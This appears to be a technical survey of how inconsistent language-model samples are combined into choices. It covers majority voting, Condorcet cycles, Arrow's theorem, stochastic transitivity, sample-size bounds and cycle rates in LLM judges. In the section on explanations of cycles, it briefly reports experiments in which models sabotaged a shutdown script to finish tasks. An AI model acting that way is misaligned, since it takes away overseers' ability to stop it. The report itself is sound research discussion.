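# Combining inconsistent language-model samples into coherent system choices

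## Inconsistent samples, coherent choices and the voting paradox

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Each answer is called a sample. Many systems now draw several samples and combine them into one choice by voting, averaging or using a second model to evaluate them.

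Whether those choices fit together is a separate question from whether each sample made sense. Most of the relevant theory predates language models and comes from social choice theory, which studies how a group turns many rankings into one decision, and from the theory of rational choice in economics and philosophy. Here, saying that a sample "prefers" A to B means only that its text picks A over B, whatever happens inside the network.

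### Why one model gives several answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw spreads beyond the most likely token. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but in practice repeated runs still differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that designers choose from the randomness that hardware and software add, which persists at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this added randomness in token probabilities across several kinds of chip and several batch sizes (the number of prompts a chip processes together). Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved a good deal, so hardware and software matter most where the model is already split between tokens.

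*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero on two small, older models. About 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and about 9% with llama3.1-8b produced distinct outputs. Altering the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%, and at temperature 0.7 nearly every run produced a new text. These counts overstate the disagreement that matters for a decision, because two texts can differ in every sentence and still recommend the same option.

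Changing the order of the options can change a model's recommendation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed four language-model judges pairs of news summaries in both orders and forced a choice each time. Swapping the order flipped the verdict on 24% of pairs in the best case and 53% in the worst, usually in favour of the summary next to the article in the prompt. The effect is generally milder in multiple-choice exams. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the correct answer. In one setup the smallest model lost 56.9 points when the answer moved from (A) to (B), but for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 the gap between the best and worst positions averaged under 5 points, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.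 The two results are compatible because an exam question has a right answer for the model to find, whereas the summaries were equal in length and close to paraphrases of each other, so position could decide the verdict. Adding options also increased the bias in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), where predictions drifted towards the front of the list as it grew, even when the numbering ran backwards.

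In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and moral dilemmas, presenting each pair in four wordings and both orders. Even with wording and order held fixed, the choices departed from what a single ranking plus independent noise could produce.

### The procedure makes the choice

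A deployed system's choice comes from a whole procedure: a prompt template, a number of samples, a rule for combining them and a way of breaking ties. Two systems that run the same model with different rules can return different choices, and one can be far more consistent than the other. For example, a system could accept a summary judge's verdict only when the judge names the same summary in both orders. Zarei and colleagues found that verdicts that pass this filter almost never form cycles (at most 1.7% of fully decided triples did), even though the single verdicts behind them often flip. But the filter can leave many pairs undecided. In the worst cases, only 117 to 161 of 800 triples had all three pairs decided.

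The common ways of combining samples are these:

- Pairwise majority puts every pair of options to the samples and records which option more of them prefer.
- A plurality vote returns the answer that occurs most often, and goes by the name self-consistency when the votes are the final answers of several chains of reasoning.
- Averaging takes a score or a probability for each option from each sample and returns the option with the highest mean.
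- Best-of-N draws N candidate answers and returns the one that a scorer, such as a reward model or a judge, rates highest.
- Order averaging asks one question with the options in several orders and combines the answers.
- Debate has several model instances criticise each other's answers before they, or a judge, settle on one.

### Four grades of coherence

"Coherent" can have a weak or strong meaning, so this section builds up the definition one requirement at a time. The table gives a minimal example that violates each requirement.

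| Demand | The system picks | and also picks |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A over B, and B over C | C over A |
| Menu consistency | A from {A, B, C} | B from {A, B} |
| Indifference to presentation | A, when the prompt lists A first | B, when the prompt lists B first |
| Expected utility | A over B | a coin toss between B and C over a coin toss between A and C |

Transitivity on one menu (the set of options in one decision) means that a system which ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Language models judging long-form answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) violated transitivity at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested for a subtler violation, in which a model picks A over B and an improved A over A, but B over the improved A. They wrote each of 100 statements in seven versions, from least to most attractive,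 and compared every version with the same rivals. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the statement rose or held steady through all seven versions in only 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with reasoning. A single small dip fails the whole series, so some of those failures are probably noise.

A cycle in a relation is contradictory only when the relation is supposed to rank things from better to worse. As Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) point out in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, the rules of rock-paper-scissors are consistent even though rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock.

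Menu consistency requires that an option chosen from a large menu stay chosen when other options drop out. For a system that always returns exactly one option, this implies that pairwise choices are transitive. If the pairwise choices among three options form a cycle, then "*every* option loses to another", as *Back to Blackwell* (2026) puts it, so the system will change its pick from all three when the only option left is the one that beats it. Transitivity, however, doesn't imply menu consistency. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyses the attraction effect, a well-known pattern in human choice. People choose y over x more often than not, but x overtakes y when the menu gains a decoy that is plainly worse than x but not plainly worse than y. This can happen without a cycle among the pairwise choices.

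*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) ran the corresponding test on a commercial decision model. Adding one option changed the top choice on 5–6% of items, or on 15% when the added option was a clone of an existing one. Switching to the added option would break no rule, so the change in relative odds between the two original options is better evidence. An added option similar to the wrong answer took probability from it and shifted the log-odds towards the right answer by about 0.1, a small shift in the opposite direction to the attraction effect.

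The next requirement is indifference to presentation, meaning the choice should stay the same when the order, labels or wording change but the options do not. The flipped summary verdicts violate it. Someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and people can reasonably disagree about a rewording that shifts the emphasis.

Expected-utility maximisation extends the demand to gambles. It requires a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the system picks gamble X over gamble Y exactly when the probability-weighted average of u is higher for X. Such a function exists if the system's preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that any two gambles be comparable, and transitivity is the same condition as before. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else. Independence requires that mixing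 both gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverse a preference. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four axioms and found that compliance was consistently higher with thinking enabled. Models' numerical judgments can be inconsistent even without gambles. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two stated prices should equal the payment that makes the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other, but no single utility function reproduced the answers faithfully.

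### Three samples and a cycle

Combining samples can remove incoherence, as the order filter did for the summary judges, but it can also create incoherence where the samples had none. Suppose a system samples three rankings of three options and gets ABC, BCA and CAB, with the best option first.

| Head-to-head vote | Sample 1 (ABC) | Sample 2 (BCA) | Sample 3 (CAB) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
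| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Every sample is transitive, but the majority relation, which is the list of head-to-head winners, forms a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A different pair of samples forms the majority in each vote, so no sample is on the winning side all three times. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and this example has none.

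Drawing more samples need not remove a majority cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) assigns weights to the same three rankings. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the shares of ABC, BCA and CAB. Only BCA puts B above A, so p(A,B), the probability that a random sample prefers A to B, is 1 − a₂. Similarly, p(B,C) = 1 − a₃ and p(C,A) = 1 − a₁. If every share is below one half, all three probabilities exceed one half and the majority preferences form a cycle. If one ranking has more than half of the samples, the majority preferences match that ranking. With equal shares, three thousand samples give the same cycle as three. A stochastic transitivity condition on the choice probabilities rules out such a cycle.

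A system that runs a knockout instead of counting all three pairwise votes will still return an answer, but it will hide the cycle, and the answer will depend on the order of the rounds. If A faces B first, C wins the final. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins. The option that sits out the first round always wins. Arrow later defended the demand for a transitive result on roughly the ground that a collective choice shouldn't depend on the path to it.

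As early as 1954, Kenneth May treated the parts of a single chooser as voters to explain why individual people make cyclic choices. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria is applying majority rule to those criteria, so their preferences can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example is a problem for one voting rule. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could do better, and proved that with three or more options none can meet all of the following conditions. For "person" in the original, read "sample":

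- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that the samples might contain.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if every sample ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one sample, such as the first drawn, whose strict preferences always carry over to the result whatever the others contain.
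- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for A against B depends only on how the samples rank A against B.

Pairwise majority meets every condition except the ordering one, as Livson and Prokopenko (2025) note in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They also prove the stronger result that any rule meeting the other four conditions will, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle through all the options, so no option comes out on top and no ranking can be recovered.

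(Independence is easy to confuse with menu consistency. Independence keeps the menu fixed and lets the rankings change; menu consistency keeps the rankings fixed and takes options off the menu. Scholars still dispute whether Arrow mixed up two such conditions himself, in his example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in.)

Every working system therefore gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions. A system that reports pairwise majorities and accepts occasional cycles gives up social ordering. A designer who wants to keep the ordering can instead give up unrestricted domain, by assuming that certain combinations of rankings won't occur. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top, if the options lie along a line, each voter has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point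 on either side, and the number of voters is odd. Samples that disagree only about the size of a dose or a budget might well meet these conditions. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB can't meet them however the options are arranged along the line, as Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

The Borda count violates independence. It awards points for position, say four for first place down to one for last. With the rankings ABCD, BACD and BACD, B gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the first sample moves B to last place, giving ACDB, B falls to 9 and A wins, although no sample has changed its ranking of A against B.

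Returning one designated sample gives up non-dictatorship. This may matter less here than in politics, because samples have no right to be heard, and the result is transitive if the sample is. But the next call draws a fresh sample, perhaps with a different ranking, so cycles can reappear across calls. Few people would choose to give up unanimity, which a hard-coded ranking that ignores the samples would violate.

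Arrow's framework allows only rankings as input, and using scores or grades is one way to avoid its limits. For example, ranking options by their median grade satisfies the natural counterparts of all five conditions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the grades must mean the same thing to every voter. If voters may apply very different thresholds, a closely related impossibility result applies. Amartya Sen showed that numerical utilities don't avoid the impossibility either unless they are comparable between individuals. If they are comparable, they can be averaged, and Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which the combined utility must be a weighted sum.

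### What a cycle costs

The standard reason for caring about cycles is the money pump. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. It swaps A for C, then C for B, then pays a small fee to swap B for A, so it ends up with A minus the fee. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants that an agent with foresight escapes this version by stopping at C, because it prefers C to the A minus the fee that it would end up with. He answers with a pump that collects the fee first. The agent can pay at once and keep A. If it refuses, it is offered B for A, and if it refuses that too, it is offered C for A. Working backwards, it would take C at the last offer, so it would take B at the middle one, and it prefers A minus the fee to B. So it pays, though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. The simpler pump is enough to exploit a model that a program calls afresh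 for each decision, with no record of earlier trades, because the model takes every choice in isolation. The reply is that a cycle does harm only if someone can exploit it or if the choices repeat. If a system ranks three summaries once, the only harm is that the winner is arbitrary. A purchasing agent that deals with counterparties all day is much more exposed, and a coding agent that keeps rewriting A into C, C into B and B back into A will use up its budget even without an adversary.

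## What majority voting recovers from repeated pairwise choices

Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer sometimes removes a cycle. It can also make a cycle that appears in about a quarter of runs appear in all of them. The outcome depends on whether the choice probabilities p(A,B) satisfy a condition that economists and psychologists devised for people whose choices vary from day to day.

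Assume for now that a program asks about each pair in separate calls, always with the same prompt, and that no answer influences another.

### Three forms of stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity applies to fixed choices, but a model that picks A over B 60% of the time doesn't always make the same choice. The theory therefore puts conditions on p(A,B), the probability that the model picks A over B. Each condition sets a minimum for p(A,C) when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least ½.

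| Form | Floor for p(A,C) | Floor when p(A,B) = 0.8 and p(B,C) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | ½ | 0.5 |
| Moderate | min{p(A,B), p(B,C)} | 0.6 |
| Strong | max{p(A,B), p(B,C)} | 0.8 |

The floor must hold for every set of three options, whichever of them is labelled A, B or C. The strong form implies the moderate form, which implies the weak form (*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, 2015). In a snack experiment described in Si's *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. The 61% is above the weak and moderate floors (50% and 58%) but well below the strong floor (84%).

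Single-ordering noise models satisfy the strong form. In the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings, each option has a score s, and

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

In the simplest Thurstone model, every comparison adds fresh, independent noise from the same normal distribution to each score, and the higher total wins. This gives p(A,B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√2)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Both models have the form p(A,B) = F(s_A − s_B), where F is increasing and F(0) = ½, and the proof uses only these properties. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are at least ½, then s_A − s_B and s_B − s_C are both at least 0, so their sum, s_A − s_C, is at least as large as either of them. Since F is increasing, p(A,C) is at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C).

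*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves the weak form for noise of any distribution, not just the bell curve, provided that the noise is independent and identically distributed across options. Thurstone also allowed noise that is larger for some options than for others, or correlated between them. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues give the formula for this version, which divides the score gap by the spread of the noise in that comparison. If the comparison between A and C is unusually noisy, p(A,C) can drop below the strong floor. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), it can't drop below the moderate one.

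### Where the vote settles

Suppose the program draws n samples for each pair. As n grows, the share of samples that prefer A to B approaches p(A,B), by the law of large numbers. A's chance of winning the vote therefore tends to 1 if p(A,B) is above ½ and to 0 if it is below. If no probability is exactly ½, the limiting majority relation is transitive exactly when weak stochastic transitivity holds. As Si observes, this condition is the transitivity of the relation "chosen at least half the time".

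Exact ties prevent this. Suppose p(A,B) = p(A,C) = 0.5 and p(B,C) = 0.7. With an odd number of samples n, the majority vote on each tied pair is a coin toss no matter how large n is. For large n, B almost always beats C, so the votes form a cycle whenever A beats B and C beats A, which happens about a quarter of the time. If p(A,B) and p(A,C) are 0.49 instead, the vote eventually settles on the ranking BCA.

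When a model gives its verdict in one token, a single answer at temperature zero matches the majority from an unlimited number of samples, hardware noise aside. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, which can move a probability towards ½ or away from it but never across it. A single answer is not enough for a model that reasons before it answers, since its verdict depends on which chain of reasoning it sampled.

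### Two cases that look alike

Take p(A,B) = 0.6 and p(B,C) = 0.6, and let p(A,C) be 0.55 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. One sample per pair can form a cycle in either direction, A over B over C over A or the reverse, so the chance of a cycle is

- first case: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.162 + 0.088 = 25%
- second case: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.198 + 0.072 = 27%

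Now let a majority decide each pair.

| Samples per pair | Chance of a cycle, p(A,C) = 0.55 | Chance of a cycle, p(A,C) = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 27% |
| 11 | 25% | 38% |
| 101 | 15% | 81% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The first case satisfies the weak form, so voting removes the cycle and leaves the ranking ABC. The second case violates it, and voting makes the cycle certain. Even in the first case, voting over eleven samples per pair has almost no effect.

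(The first case isn't Bradley–Terry in disguise, by the way. Two steps of 0.6 would put p(A,C) at 0.69 in that model, and 0.55 fails even the moderate form. A transitive majority relation is thus poor evidence that one score per option lies behind the samples.)

A little algebra shows how much a cycle rate can reveal. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) exceed ½, with a minus sign where they fall short. The single-sample cycle rate then works out at

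¼ + ab + bc + ca.

If each choice is a fair coin flip, single samples form a cycle ¼ of the time, the same rate as in the first case. In a majority cycle a, b and c all have the same sign, so the rate is above ¼. A rate below ¼ on a given triple therefore rules out a majority cycle, but a rate between ¼ and ½ can occur with or without one. For example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55, single samples form a cycle 37% of the time, more often than in the second case, yet majority voting still removes the cycle.

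In practice, researchers don't know the true cycle rate for each triple. They usually report an average over many triples, based on one or a few verdicts per pair. An average of 3% could mean that every triple occasionally forms a cycle, or that 3% of triples always do. Majority voting removes the occasional cycles but preserves the consistent ones, and distinguishing the two cases requires repeated samples of the same pairs. If each sample is a complete ranking, the single-sample cycle rate is zero, but the majority can still form a cycle, as it did with ABC, BCA and CAB.

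### How many samples a vote needs

Let d be the margin, the distance between p(A,B) and ½. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a vote of n samples gets the pair wrong or ends in a tie:

P(error on one pair) ≤ e^(−2nd²).

With m options there are m(m−1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one vote goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so if d is the smallest margin,

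P(error on any pair) ≤ (m(m−1)/2) · e^(−2nd²).

Taking n = ln(m(m−1)/(2δ)) / (2d²) samples per pair is enough to keep this below a tolerance δ. With a margin d of 0.05 and a tolerance δ of 5%, the formula gives 600 samples for a single pair, 819 per pair for three options (2,457 in all), and 1,361 per pair for ten options (61,245 in all). The bound is conservative, and about 270 samples would be enough for a single pair.

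The number of samples needed per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, so extra options add little to it. It also grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the samples needed. A single pair with a margin of 0.25 needs 24 samples, and one with a margin of 0.01 needs 14,979. Suppose that among ten options 44 of the 45 pairs have a margin of 0.25 and one has a margin of 0.01. At the same overall tolerance, the 44 clear pairs need 2,420 samples in total and the near-tie needs 34,012, or 93% of all samples. More sophisticated procedures have the same inverse-square growth. This is true even of the algorithm in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019), which needs no advance knowledge of the margins and, given the strong form and some mild conditions, matches the theoretical minimum up to constant factors.

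Settling a near-tie often isn't worth the money. Under the strong form, the closest calls are between neighbours in the ranking, so an error on one such pair only swaps the two and still leaves a consistent ranking. In the first case above, the closest call is between A and C, the top and bottom options, so an error there produces a cycle. The strong form also lets a designer pool evidence across pairs. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* reports that under this form the error in the estimated choice probabilities shrinks as the list of options grows, whereas the two weaker forms "do not permit meaningful estimation".

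More samples reduce only sampling error. If the prompt always lists A first and the model tends to pick the first option, the vote converges on the biased answer.

### What the vote throws away

A majority relation records only which option won each pair, so 51–49 and 99–1 look the same. This matters most when there is a cycle. In the second case above, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by only 55 to 45. A rule that uses the vote shares can discard the weakest result, C over A, and return ABC. A rule that uses only the majority relation has no reason to discard one result rather than another, because the cycle is symmetrical. The Borda count and other averaging methods keep some of the information in the vote shares but have drawbacks of their own.

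A near-unanimous vote doesn't mean that one option is much better than the other. A model that compares a gift of $101 with a gift of $100 should pick the larger almost every time, even though the difference is only $1.

### Measures of inconsistency

The standard diagnostics take one verdict per pair, from a single sample or from a vote, and measure how far the verdicts are from a ranking. The oldest counts circular triads, which are sets of three options whose verdicts form a cycle. The count needs only the number of wins for each option. In a transitive triple exactly one option beats the other two, and an option with w wins does this in w(w−1)/2 triples. The number of circular triads among m options is therefore

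T = m(m−1)(m−2)/6 − Σ w(w−1)/2,

where the sum runs over all the options. T can't exceed T_max, which is (m³ − m)/24 for odd m and (m³ − 4m)/24 for even m. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, from 1940, is

ζ = 1 − T/T_max.

ζ equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for verdicts that are as circular as possible. For long lists, T_max approaches a quarter of all triples, which is also the average number that form cycles when fair coin tosses decide the verdicts. So a ζ near 0 means the verdicts are about as orderly as coin tosses, and 1 − ζ is about four times the share of triples that form cycles.

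Another measure is the smallest number of verdicts one must reverse to get a ranking. It can differ greatly from the triad count. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who prefers higher-numbered objects to lower-numbered ones, on a scale from 0 to 101, with a single exception. Reversing that exception always gives a ranking, but the number of cyclic triads depends on which pair it involves. If 0 beats 2, there is one cyclic triad. If 0 beats 101, there are 100, because every object in between completes one.

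Descriptive scores can also mislead about individual choosers. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the choices of 30 people who had faced each of ten pairs of lotteries 20 times. The original study's index of intransitivity had classed 18 of them as intransitive, but Brown and colleagues compared explicit probability models instead. Weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for eight people, a mixture of transitive orderings for six, and a model that allows intransitive preferences for only seven. One person with an index of 0.42 was probably transitive, while the choices of another with 0.30 were very strong evidence against both transitive models. The remaining nine people could not be classified, even with 20 choices per pair, which is more than most tests of language models collect.

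None of these measures detects a consistent bias. A judge that always picks the first option in the prompt gets a perfect ζ if the program always lists the options in the same order.

### Cycle rates in language-model judges

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models judge eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1, all well behind the current frontier. Each judge compared every pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria, including coherence and fluency. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge and criterion, but between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one cycle.

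Gupta and Kumar conclude that low averages mask serious inconsistency on particular articles, which Mistral's coherence judgments support but Llama's do not. Each article's eight summaries make 56 triples, so even rare cycles will affect many articles. If cycles occurred independently at Llama's rate of 0.8% of triples, 36% of articles would have at least one, close to the observed 33%. Under the same assumption, Mistral's 4.1% rate would put a cycle in 90% of articles, but only half had any, and in the worst article 30.4% of triples were circular. That is 17 circular triples, when the maximum for eight options is 20 and coin tosses average 14, so the judge may have had no usable preference on that article. Taking the majority of three samples can't settle whether it did, because even with independent samples the majority reverses a 55% preference 43% of the time.

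They also repaired the cycles by making as few reversals as possible, then checked whether the resulting rankings of the eight summarising systems agreed better with human ratings. Compared with counting wins, agreement rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for the other two. Each change came from a single pair of systems swapping places, so this comparison is too coarse to show whether repair helps.

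Inconsistency rises when the options are similar in quality, as it should if near-ties drive it. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen models judge six candidate answers to each of 650 questions. They counted the fewest changes that would turn the verdicts into a ranking, ties allowed, and recorded how often a verdict failed to reverse when the two answers swapped places. Inconsistency was about 200% higher when all six answers came from one capable model than when they came from six models of very different ability. Human verdicts were also inconsistent, needing 6.5 changes on average for the harder questions.

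### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

A triad count doesn't show whether a system will produce the same ranking in another run. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two extreme systems. One draws a random ranking at the start of each run and answers every pair from it, so its ζ is always 1 even though its rankings in different runs are unrelated. The other gives the same verdicts in every run, including cycles, and derives the same ranking from them each time, despite a low ζ.

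Pokharel and colleagues tested real models on two tasks where the ranking would matter a great deal. In one, the model decided which of two households seeking homeless services in St. Louis was more vulnerable, using questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. In the other, it decided which of two emergency patients to see first, using 500 patients from a Boston hospital. They used three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Each run compared a random 40% of the pairs and converted the choices into a ranking. They measured agreement between two runs with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings.

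| Cases to rank | Llama: ζ, τ | DeepSeek: ζ, τ | Qwen: ζ, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 young people | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.839, 0.925 |
| 698 families | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.793, 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900, 0.895 | 0.839, 0.896 | 0.819, 0.897 |

On every task, Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest τ, so choosing a model by ζ alone would give a different result from choosing by τ alone. For the families, Qwen was the least consistent within a run but by some way the most stable between runs. For the emergency patients, the three values of τ were nearly equal. τ also partly reflects which pairs were drawn, because the two runs used different pairs and would have disagreed somewhat even if every verdict had been fixed.

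These values of ζ mean that about 2% to 5% of triads were circular, close to what Gupta and Kumar found. Pokharel and colleagues also report that this share stayed roughly constant as they ranked more cases. They infer that the models' errors lack the Bradley–Terry structure, because in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores the share should fall with the square of the number of options, as most pairs are then far apart and easy to judge. But the constant share is not evidence against Bradley–Terry, because they obtained the shorter lists by picking cases at random from the full one. A random subset of a fixed set of verdicts has the same expected share of circular triads as the whole set, whatever process generated the verdicts.

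They advise first comparing all 435 pairs among 30 cases and computing ζ. If ζ is high but the rankings differ between runs, they recommend comparing more pairs. If ζ is low, they hold that no amount of extra data will help. That is true of verdicts on further pairs, but more samples of the same pairs might well help if the cycles resemble the first case above and not the second. Resampling probably wouldn't have helped much in these experiments, because the temperature was 0.1 and the prompts asked for the decision before the justification. For a model that answers directly, a pair that splits 60–40 at temperature 1 splits about 98–2 at 0.1, so most of the cycles in Llama's and Qwen's verdicts were probably majority cycles already. The main exception would be cycles due to position bias, since the program listed the two cases in random order in the 30-case comparisons.

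## Whether one ordering, several or none lies behind the samples

A cycle in the votes shows that the samples conflict, but not why. If the model applies one ranking with some noise, a vote over enough samples will recover it. If each sample follows one of several rankings, the vote may converge to a cycle that no single sample contains. If the model decides each pair by something other than a ranking, there may be no ranking to recover. These explanations put different limits on the choice probabilities, so researchers can partly tell them apart.

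### Four explanations of a cycle

The simplest explanation is a single ordering plus noise, as in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, where cycles are accidents of sampling.

In a mixture of orderings, each sample follows a complete ranking, but different samples follow different rankings. Under the definition Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober give in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), p(A,B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. Chawla and colleagues find such a mixture plausible for language models because they are trained on text by millions of authors with incompatible values and on feedback from many annotators.

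A model might also compare options on several attributes at once. Let A be a 7/24 chance of $5.00, B a 9/24 chance of $4.50 and C an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Suppose a chooser picks the larger prize when the chances differ by no more than 2/24, and the better chance when they differ by more. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. Amos Tversky documented such cycles in people in 1969. Song and colleagues gave 20 open-weight models gambles that had led people into cycles, and found substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many of them. This explanation differs from a mixture only if the model applies the whole rule within each sample. If it uses only the prize in one sample and only the chance in another, each sample has its own ranking and together they form a mixture.

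Finally, the samples may reflect no ordering at all, only surface cues that differ from pair to pair. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) lean toward this explanation in *The Staircase of Ethics*, which tested nine models on 3,302 moral dilemmas that escalated over five steps. They report that the models' priorities shifted and were non-transitive, and they suspect that the models used local heuristics. But each step raised the stakes, which might also change the answers of a chooser with stable principles.

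*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why even a coherent agent's answers can vary. The first is that a question may be ambiguous, and different samples may settle on different reasonable readings. The paper cites experiments in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down in the middle of a task, but largely stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing. The second reason is indifference. If a prompt forces a choice between two options and the model prefers neither, weak cues may decide the answer. In another study the paper cites, GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison that offered one.

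### An inequality that every mixture obeys

Take any one ranking of A, B and C, and count how many of these statements are true: A is above B, B is above C, C is above A. All three can't be true, because the ranking would then be a cycle. They can't all be false either, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. The count is therefore 1 or 2 for every ranking, so its average over a mixture lies between 1 and 2. That average is the sum of the three choice probabilities:

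1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

Replacing p(C,A) with 1 − p(A,C) turns the upper limit into the usual form of the test,

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1,

which must hold however one labels the three options. A mixture can therefore produce a majority cycle only if the three winning probabilities average two-thirds or less. ABC, BCA and CAB in equal shares sit exactly at that limit.

Like the forms of stochastic transitivity, the inequality sets a lower bound on p(A,C), in this case p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1. This bound is above ½ when p(A,B) and p(B,C) add up to more than 1.5 and below ½ when they add up to less, so neither this test nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other.

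| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Majority relation | p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) | Can a mixture produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | the ranking ABC | 1.2 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | a cycle | 0.75 | Yes |

No mixture of rankings can produce the probabilities in the first row. In such a mixture, 10% of the rankings would put B above A and 10% would put C above B. At least 80% would then be in the order A, B, C, so p(A,C) would have to be at least 0.8, but it is 0.6. A mixture can produce the second row, where a vote over 1,001 samples per pair made a cycle almost certain. It does so if, out of every 20 samples, 4 follow ABC, 5 follow BAC, 3 follow BCA and 8 follow CAB.

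A failed test rules out any mixture of orderings, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, because each draw of their noisy scores ranks the options. A pass is much weaker evidence, since fair coin tosses on every pair also pass, and three pairwise probabilities picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 pass two times out of three. If each call covers only one pair, the data can't show whether the sample that preferred A to B would also have preferred B to C.

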